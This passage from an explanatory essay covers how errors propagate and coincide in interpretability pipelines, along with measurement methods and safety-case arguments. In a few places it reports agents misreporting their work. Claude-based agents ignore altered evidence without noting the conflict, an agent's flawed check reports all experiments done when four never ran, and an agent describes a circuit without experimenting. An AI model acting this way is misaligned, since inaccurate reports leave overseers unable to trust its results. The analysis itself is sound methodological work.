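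An experiment that changes the evidence avoids this difficulty. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the data supporting the correct answer to a biological question, or altered the data to support the opposite answer. Agents built on Claude noticed the removal but often gave the original answer, and still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. They may have known the answer from training, which would make it reasonable to distrust the altered data, but in most runs where they kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

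Errors can also pass through several steps before anything looks wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hand-offs between the original error and its first visible symptom. In one set of runs, invented facts became visible after a median of 5 steps and misread observations after 8.5. One of the systems detected problems in 41% of its failed runs, but its responses didn't fix them. All these runs failed, so we can't tell from them how often agents recover. They suggest that the step where an error becomes visible is a poor guide to where it started.

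### Whose mistake it is

Whether a model corrects an error depends partly on where the error appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. On average, 14 open models without extended reasoning were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the mistake was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake closed most of the gap, so the models could often correct the error but didn't do so without a prompt.

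This seems to favour pipelines that call the language model separately for each step, because the earlier output arrives as part of the question. But the benefit may be small for errors that models make themselves. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught only 4 to 11%. Inserted errors are often slips that the model would not have made itself. An explainer that wrongly places Hobbs in Texas will probably accept "towns in Texas" from any source.

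The number of steps that receive the error also matters. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, gave false information to teams of language model agents that answer questions together. When every agent that read the question received it, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, presumably because the others still had correct information. In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, a wrong feature description reaches the grouping step, the refinement step and both tests of the groups, so it is closer to the case where every agent received the false information.

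A flawed check can make an error permanent. In a case from *Into the Unknown* (2026), an agent wrote a program to confirm that it had completed all its planned experiments. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, but the agent had never scheduled four of the planned experiments, and the program didn't check for them. The agent relied on the program in each later review, so repeating the check added confidence but no new information.

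### Errors that survive because they look interesting

A pipeline that searches many analyses and keeps the ones that look surprising can also accumulate errors, even when no step misleads another, because a mistake can make an ordinary analysis look surprising. Suppose the explainer labels a feature for seats of government with the finance sense of "capital". The graph for a question about Texas then contains a group called "finance", which someone could mistake for a discovery about how Gemma recalls cities.

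Suppose a pipeline screens 1,000 graphs, of which 10 are truly surprising. It flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990. That gives 8 correct flags and about 20 false ones, so only 29% of the flags are right. The screen sorts 98% of all the graphs correctly, but this figure says very little about the graphs that anyone will read. In general, if a share π of graphs is truly surprising, t is the share of those that the screen finds, and f is the share of ordinary graphs that it wrongly flags,

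share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When surprising graphs are rare, the false-flag rate f affects the share of flags that are correct much more than the detection rate t does. Finding all 10 surprising graphs instead of 8 would raise that share from 29% to 34%. Cutting f from 2% to 0.2% instead would raise it to 80%.

A second screen with the same error rates also helps if its errors are independent of the first screen's. On average, about 6.4 surprising graphs and 0.4 ordinary ones would then be flagged by both screens, so 94% of the graphs flagged by both would be surprising. But if half of each screen's false flags come from faults that affect both screens, such as a noisy feature in the shared dictionary, both would flag about 10 ordinary graphs, and only 39% of the graphs flagged by both would be surprising.

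The same thing happens when a pipeline ranks graphs by a score. Suppose each score is the sum of how interesting the graph really is and a random error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average error is zero over all 1,000 graphs but about 1.9 among the ten with the highest scores, because a graph is much more likely to reach the top if its error is large and positive. An error rate measured on a random sample of graphs is therefore too low for the graphs a search selects.

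Patel and colleagues did a search of this kind. They ran their pipeline on 1,000 short Wikipedia passages and had GPT-5.4 rate each annotated graph on several criteria for how interesting it was. They used the ratings to pick 10 graphs, reviewed these by hand and presented two as interesting.

Two out of ten is close to the 29% in the example, but the figures measure different things. Patel and colleagues may have found some of the other eight graphs accurate but dull, and they offer the search as a proof of concept, not an estimate of its accuracy. Even if all eight were false alarms, the screen would have wrongly flagged only about 0.8% of the ordinary graphs. They don't report reviewing the other 990, so we don't know how many interesting graphs the ratings missed.

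One of the two graphs comes from the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". The graph contains groups of features about rivers, although the text never mentions water. When Patel and colleagues let Gemma continue, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that the river features reflect planning.

A less surprising explanation is that some of these features promote the word "Fork". The explainer could label them "rivers" because "North Fork" is a common river name, so the texts that activate them would often be about rivers. Ameisen and colleagues made this kind of mistake with their addition feature. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could use a prompt that leads to a different river word, such as "The highway follows the Flathead". If the features represent rivers, they should be active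 on that prompt too.

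## How can the dependence between errors be measured?

Shared faults and misleading inputs both show up as steps that tend to be wrong in the same analyses. To detect this pattern, researchers have to mark each step as right or wrong in every analysis, and the marks have to be consistent. If marking the same output again gives a different verdict, the pattern of joint errors will mostly reflect the marking.

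### Does one step get the same score twice?

Van der Ben and colleagues checked this for feature descriptions, using about 250 features at a time from dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a small and a mid-sized open model. Gemini Flash described each feature and then gave each description simulation, detection, fuzz and purity scores. Purity tests whether the passages that activate the feature most are the ones that express the described concept.

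They then changed one thing at a time. They used four collections of text, five random draws of ten passages from each feature's top 100, a second explainer (GPT-4o mini), and three paraphrases of each description. To measure stability, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The ICC is 1 if every feature gets the same score each time. It is 0 if knowing which feature it is tells us nothing about the score, and estimates can fall slightly below that. Two of the four scores gave these results, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

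| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Passages drawn | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

A simulation score from one random draw gives almost no information about the score the same feature would get on another draw. For one Pythia feature, the five draws produced nearly identical descriptions, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Descriptions stayed similar across all the experiments, so a researcher can't detect unstable scores by checking whether the descriptions agree.

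Part of the instability is also shared across features. Across the five draws, the average simulation score of all the Pythia features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. If the features' scores varied independently, an average over some 240 features would typically move by only about 0.02. Something that differed between runs must have moved most of the scores together. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect the passages on which the scorer tests the descriptions. A researcher who counted low scores as errors would then find the errors clustered by run, which would look the same as a common cause in the pipeline.

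This shift accounts for some of the near-zero ICCs, because the version of the ICC used for draws counts the shift as variation within features. It doesn't account for all of them, since the ten or twenty best features on one draw overlapped with the best on another about as little as random sets would.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three types of dictionary. On Pythia, the type explained at most 2% of the variance in any of the four scores, while the draw alone explained about half of the variance in simulation scores. On Apertus, the type's largest share was 11 or 15% (the paper gives both figures), for detection. The four pipeline choices together explained more variance than the type in every case. This comparison is a little unfair, since it sets four sources of variation against one, and all three types are established designs. Some variation between collections of text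 is also legitimate, because a feature may respond to something that is common in code and rare in Wikipedia. But scores differed just as much between two collections of general web text. The study didn't vary the scorer or the layer.

The high ICC for detection across explainers has two possible explanations. Both explainers may describe clear features well and muddled ones badly, in which case the score reflects the feature. Or they may make the same mistakes, which the scorer marks in the same way. We can't tell which is right from the explainers' agreement alone.

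### Circuits that change with the sample

The graph is also less stable than one might hope. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) studied methods that find a circuit by scoring every connection in a model. A connection's score is the change in the model's output when researchers replace the connection's signal with the signal from an altered prompt. The methods average these scores over many prompts and keep the strongest connections.

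In GPT-2 small, a connection's exactly computed score typically varied between prompts by about half its average. Scores from the fast approximations that most researchers use varied more, often by more than their average. Each dataset was then resampled 100 times, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and a circuit search was run on each version. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number in at least one of them, averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. Entirely new datasets of the same kind gave a higher overlap, 0.79, and it isn't obvious why.

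Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the data did. When a small Llama model had to complete a date with a later year, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 10 connections and another a circuit of 28. The two shared only three connections, a Jaccard overlap of 0.086. Yet each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so they were equally good by that standard.

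A step can therefore be reliable by one definition and unreliable by another. The two circuits are either both correct or both incorrect if "correct" means reproducing the model's answers, but at most one can be correct if it means containing the right connections. Méloux and colleagues point out that their measure treats all connections as equally important, so the most important connections could stay the same while others change. They also tested only one family of approximations.

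### When the reliability itself is uncertain

A team usually chooses its text collection and settings once and uses them throughout. If those choices affect how reliable the steps are, the steps share the uncertainty about those choices, which makes them dependent.

Suppose each step in a team's ten-step chain is right 99% of the time if the team's text collection suits the dictionary and 81% of the time if it doesn't, and the team thinks both cases equally likely. All ten steps are right 90% of the time in the good case (0.99¹⁰) and 12% of the time in the bad one (0.81¹⁰), which averages to 51%. Ten independent steps at the average reliability of 90% would all be right only 35% of the time.

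The errors can be independent within each case and still give this result. A correct first step makes the good case more likely, which raises the expected reliability of the second step from 90% to 90.9%. After nine correct steps, the tenth has a 96.5% chance of being right. Two steps are both wrong 1.81% of the time, compared with 1% if errors were independent overall. The difference, 0.81 percentage points, is the variance of the step reliability, as in Eckhardt and Lee's proof, with collections of text in place of inputs.

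As with other common causes, the effect on redundant checks is the opposite. If three checks share a failure rate that is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and otherwise fail independently, all three fail together in 0.34% of cases, more than three times the 0.1% we would get by cubing the average rate.

Researchers can detect this kind of dependence only by comparing pipelines built with different collections. Within a single pipeline the errors look independent, because even in the bad case two steps are both wrong 3.61% of the time, which is exactly 19% of 19%. The 51% figure also doesn't describe any actual pipeline, since the real figure is either 90% or 12%. It is a reasonable estimate for someone who has to decide before checking anything, but checking 20 outputs of a single step would usually distinguish the two cases, since we would expect 0.2 errors in the good case and 3.8 in the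 bad one.

### Counting errors that coincide

The basic measurement is a two-way table. Researchers run the pipeline on cases with known answers, mark two steps on every case, and count the four possible outcomes. For 1,000 analyses, the result might look like this:

| | Groups right | Groups wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels right | 925 | 25 |
| Labels wrong | 25 | 25 |

Each step is wrong in 50 of the 1,000 analyses, so if the errors were independent, both steps would be wrong in about 2.5 analyses (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05). Here both are wrong in 25, ten times as many. To count these overlaps, researchers have to check both steps on the same cases. Patel and colleagues tested their labels on one set of graphs and their search for the middle concept on another, so their results give the reliability of each step but not how often both are wrong.

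The table doesn't show why the errors coincide. A wrong label may have caused the bad grouping, or one fault may have caused both errors. To tell which, the researchers can rerun the grouping step on the same cases with corrected labels. If 15 of the 25 bad groupings disappear, the labels probably caused those 15. The other 10 probably have another cause, such as a noisy feature or a difficult prompt. To check whether difficulty is responsible, the researchers can make separate tables for easy and hard prompts. If errors coincide ten times as often as expected by chance overall, but hardly more often than chance within each table, difficulty explains most of the dependence.

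Marking mistakes can make the errors in the table look less or more dependent than they are. If the marker gets 5% of the verdicts wrong, independently for each step, the apparent error rates rise to 9.5%, and the errors seem to coincide three times as often as expected by chance, instead of ten times. If the steps are independent but the marker misunderstands 2% of cases and marks both steps as wrong in all of them, the errors seem to coincide almost five times as often as expected by chance. A marker who judges the second step after seeing the verdict on the first is likely to make the second kind of mistake, so it is safer to have different people mark the two steps.

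### Swapping one component at a time

A table for two steps shows that their errors are related. To find the component responsible, researchers can rerun the pipeline on the same cases with one component replaced and see which errors persist. Suppose a pipeline reached 60 false claims. With invented figures, reruns might give:

| Rerun | Of the 60 false claims, still reached |
|---|---|
| Same components, new random draw | 48 |
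| New scorer | 45 |
| New explainer | 41 |
| New dictionary | 20 |

In the first row, the baseline, 12 false claims disappear without any replacement because of the kind of random variation that van der Ben and colleagues measured. Compared with this baseline, the new explainer removes only seven more false claims, and the new dictionary removes 28 more. The 20 that survive a new dictionary may come from the explainer, from the prompts, or from a gap that both dictionaries share. The researchers should also count the new false claims in each rerun, because a replacement that removes 40 and adds 40 leaves the total unchanged.

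It makes sense here to compare claims rather than features, because no feature in one dictionary counts as "the same" as a given feature in another. Van der Ben and colleagues had this problem when they compared types of dictionary, and had to compare whole distributions of scores instead.

Replacing one component at a time misses errors that have two sufficient causes. If the dictionary has only a muddled Texas feature and the explainer would misread even a clean one, replacing either one alone leaves the claim false, so the comparison attributes the error to neither. Running all eight combinations of two dictionaries, two explainers and two scorers would expose such cases. Patel and colleagues' experiment with three judges varies only the scorer.

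### How many cases it takes

Joint errors are rare when the steps are good, so it takes many cases to count them. Suppose two steps err at rates e₁ and e₂, and researchers want an 80% chance of noticing that the errors coincide twice as often as chance, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They need enough cases for about nine coincidences under independence, which is roughly 9/(e₁e₂) cases. Stronger dependence is much easier to see:

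| Error rate of each step | Joint errors if independent | Cases needed to notice twice as many | Cases needed to notice ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 900 | 30 |
| 5% | 1 in 400 | 3,600 | 120 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 90,000 | 3,000 |

Ten steps form 45 pairs. If we test each pair with a 5% risk of a false alarm, we would expect about two false alarms even if every pair were independent. A stricter threshold would avoid these but require more cases to detect real dependence.

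The time required depends on what people have to check. Birardi and Paulo estimate two hours per graph, so 3,600 graphs would take an expert about four working years. Kim and colleagues needed about eight hours to label the 233 features in their reference set, or two minutes each, so checking 3,600 single features would take around 120 hours.

Researchers can save some of this work by marking the first step on all 3,600 cases, of which about 180 will be wrong, and then marking the second step only on those 180 and a random sample of the rest. Choosing cases that are likely to go wrong would also help, but the results then have to be reweighted to match the real mix of cases, since hard cases produce joint errors by themselves.

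Weak dependence is a bigger problem for redundant checks. With an error rate of 5% and a β of 1% in the beta-factor model, three checks all fail together about five times as often as they would if they were independent. But any two of them fail together only 18% more often than they would if independent, and researchers would need more than 80,000 cases to detect that difference. They could detect the dependence with around 9,000 cases by counting how often all three fail together. Finding no correlation in a few hundred cases is therefore very weak evidence that three checks are independent.

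Hunter's bound uses joint error rates to raise the guaranteed reliability of a chain, but it needs particular care with small samples. The bound is highest when built from the pairs of steps that fail together most often, and some pairs will appear to do so by chance. If ten steps have independent 5% error rates, each pair will fail together once on average in 400 analyses, but three or four of the 45 pairs will probably fail together three times or more. A researcher who built the bound from those pairs would overestimate how much the errors overlap. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the pairs in advance, for instance neighbouring steps, or by choosing them on half the cases and measuring their joint error rates on the other half.

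Researchers who only want the reliability of the chain don't need to count how often pairs of errors occur together. They can check every step in 100 randomly chosen analyses and count the analyses with no errors. If there are 60, the chain's reliability is probably between 50% and 70%, whatever the dependence between the steps. The joint counts help researchers find which component to fix and predict how much a second check would add.

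### Where the known answers come from

Measuring this dependence requires cases where the right interpretation is already known. One way to create them is to plant a mechanism in a model, either by writing its weights by hand or by training it on a task that it can solve in few ways. Researchers then test whether the pipeline finds the mechanism they planted. The artificial task with a cue word, which forces a model to copy its answer or look it up, is close to this.

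Planted mechanisms are unrealistically tidy. A model with only one job is less likely to pack several concepts into one neuron or keep backup components, and a dictionary can more easily cover everything the model represents. Missing and muddled features are probably among the main reasons steps fail together, so a test without them is likely to make the steps look more accurate and more independent than they are. Designers can also plant only mechanisms they have thought of, which tend to be ones that a short sentence can describe.

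Small real models are more natural, and researchers can check them by brute force. But Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were less stable in Llama models with about a billion parameters than in the much smaller GPT-2, so step reliabilities may fall as models grow. The language models that do the interpreting have also been trained on descriptions of the best-studied circuits in small models, which is how the agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* could describe a circuit without running an experiment.

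Méloux and colleagues argue that the notion of one correct circuit is often ill-defined, because several circuits can satisfy the same criteria. If the answer key contains one of these circuits and a pipeline finds another, the graph, the groups and the final sentence would all count as wrong, and the table would show three joint errors where there may be none. A key that lists behaviour, such as what the model should answer after a particular swap, avoids some of this problem, because any adequate account of the mechanism has to predict that behaviour.

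The third source is a panel of experts who judge real cases. The study by Kim and colleagues gives some idea of how much extra experts help. One expert's labels, extended by a classifier, scored between 0.37 and 0.41 against the reference set, where 1 is a perfect match. Pairs scored 0.50 to 0.54, and all three experts together scored 0.62. Most of the gain came from three people having looked at more features by hand than one had. Replacing the classifiers' guesses with these hand labels changed 259 labels, with a net gain of 158 correct ones.

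Majority voting added much less. It could apply only to the 33 features that more than one expert had labelled by hand, and it changed 21 labels for a net gain of nine. Kim and colleagues think voting helped because the disagreements were systematic. Since the experts differed mainly in strictness, a vote among three tends to settle on the middle standard. But voting can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares. The net gain is weak evidence about how much voting helps in general, because only 13 features had labels from all three experts and the reference labels came from one author.

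Panels also see nearly the same evidence as the pipeline. Suppose an explainer is wrong about 10% of features, and experts reading the same passages make the same mistake on half of those. The panel will then report an error rate of 5%. The errors it misses are the ones most likely to affect every step that uses those passages. A panel should therefore have evidence that the pipeline didn't use, such as the words a feature promotes or the effect of increasing its activation.

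Planted mechanisms, small models and panels have different weaknesses, so a result that holds up in all three would be stronger evidence than a larger sample from just one. Safety engineers have tried to calculate how much stronger it would be.

### Two lines of evidence for one claim

Operators of a nuclear plant that relies on software to shut down the reactor have to justify a claim about how rarely the software fails. They sometimes use two separate arguments, or legs. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) mentions the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B plant as an example. It describes each leg as evidence and assumptions that together support a claim with a certain confidence.

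Take the claim that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The first leg could be a test of 4,603 demands without a failure. Software that failed once in 1,000 would pass this test only 1% of the time (0.999⁴⁶⁰³), so the test gives 99% confidence, provided that the test demands resemble real ones. If the engineers have some doubt about that, and we pessimistically treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is, then

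doubt about the claim ≤ α × P(assumption holds) + P(assumption fails)

where α is the doubt that remains when the assumption holds, here 1%. If the engineers are 99% sure of the assumption, the bound is 1.99%, about twice what the test alone suggests. They can shrink α by running more tests, but no number of tests brings the bound below 1%. An interpretability team that runs its scorer on ever more passages has the same problem if it isn't sure that the scorer measures the right thing.

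A second leg is meant to get around this limit. It could be a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. The proof rests on a different assumption, that the specification describes what the plant needs. Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs independent if their doubts multiply, so that two legs with 90% confidence give 99% together. Two independent legs with 1.99% doubt each would leave about 0.04%, a fiftieth of the doubt left by one leg. If the 1% doubt about assumptions is common to both legs, however, about 1.01% remains (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01²), which is about half the doubt left by one leg.

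Bloomfield and Littlewood think that real arguments are unlikely to be independent. They cite a study which found that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, despite many separate laboratories and constant peer review. They also note that dependence could help. If engineers know the first leg's weak point, they can design the second to avoid it, and in theory the two could then do better than independent legs. For the Texas claim, that would mean adding a test that doesn't use the dictionary, such as copying raw activations from another prompt, before adding a third test that does.

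Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a probability model of an argument with a testing leg and a proof leg. In their model, the proof depends on the specification, and the testing depends on an oracle, the means of judging whether the software's response to a test was right. Someone who gets the specification wrong is more likely to get the oracle wrong too, so doubt about one leg increases doubt about the other. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third of its original size, which is a useful reduction but far smaller than multiplying the doubts would suggest.

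They also found that adding an entirely supportive second leg can leave an expert less confident than the first leg alone would. They don't say whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

Suppose an interpretability claim has an 80% chance of being true before any tests. There is also a 5% chance that a bug reveals the right answers to the scorer, which then passes everything. The first leg of the argument is a strict test, which a working scorer passes 90% of the time if the claim is true and 2% if it is false. The second leg is a long series of small checks by the same scorer. A working scorer makes mistakes, so it passes every check only 30% of the time even if the claim is true, and 20% if it is false.

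If the pipeline passes the first test, the chance that the claim is true rises from 80% to 98.1%. A perfect result on the second test alone would raise it from 80% to 85%. But after both results the chance is 95.8%, lower than after the first, because a perfect result on the second test is much more likely with the bug than without it. That result raises the probability of a bug from about 7% to 20%, and if there is a bug, the first test provides no evidence for the claim either.

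A second leg lowers confidence in a claim when its result is a strong sign that something both legs rely on has failed and only a weak sign that the claim is true. Researchers are still working out how to put numbers on such arguments in safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose a method that uses the way an argument breaks its main claim into smaller ones. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that top-level claims about AI systems are often stated as yes or no, which the evidence often can't support.

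In the example with the bug, the team can easily check for it by giving the scorer a few descriptions they know are wrong. If the scorer rejects them, the team can rule out the bug, and the two tests then support each other as intended. The first alone gives 99.4%, and both together give 99.6%.
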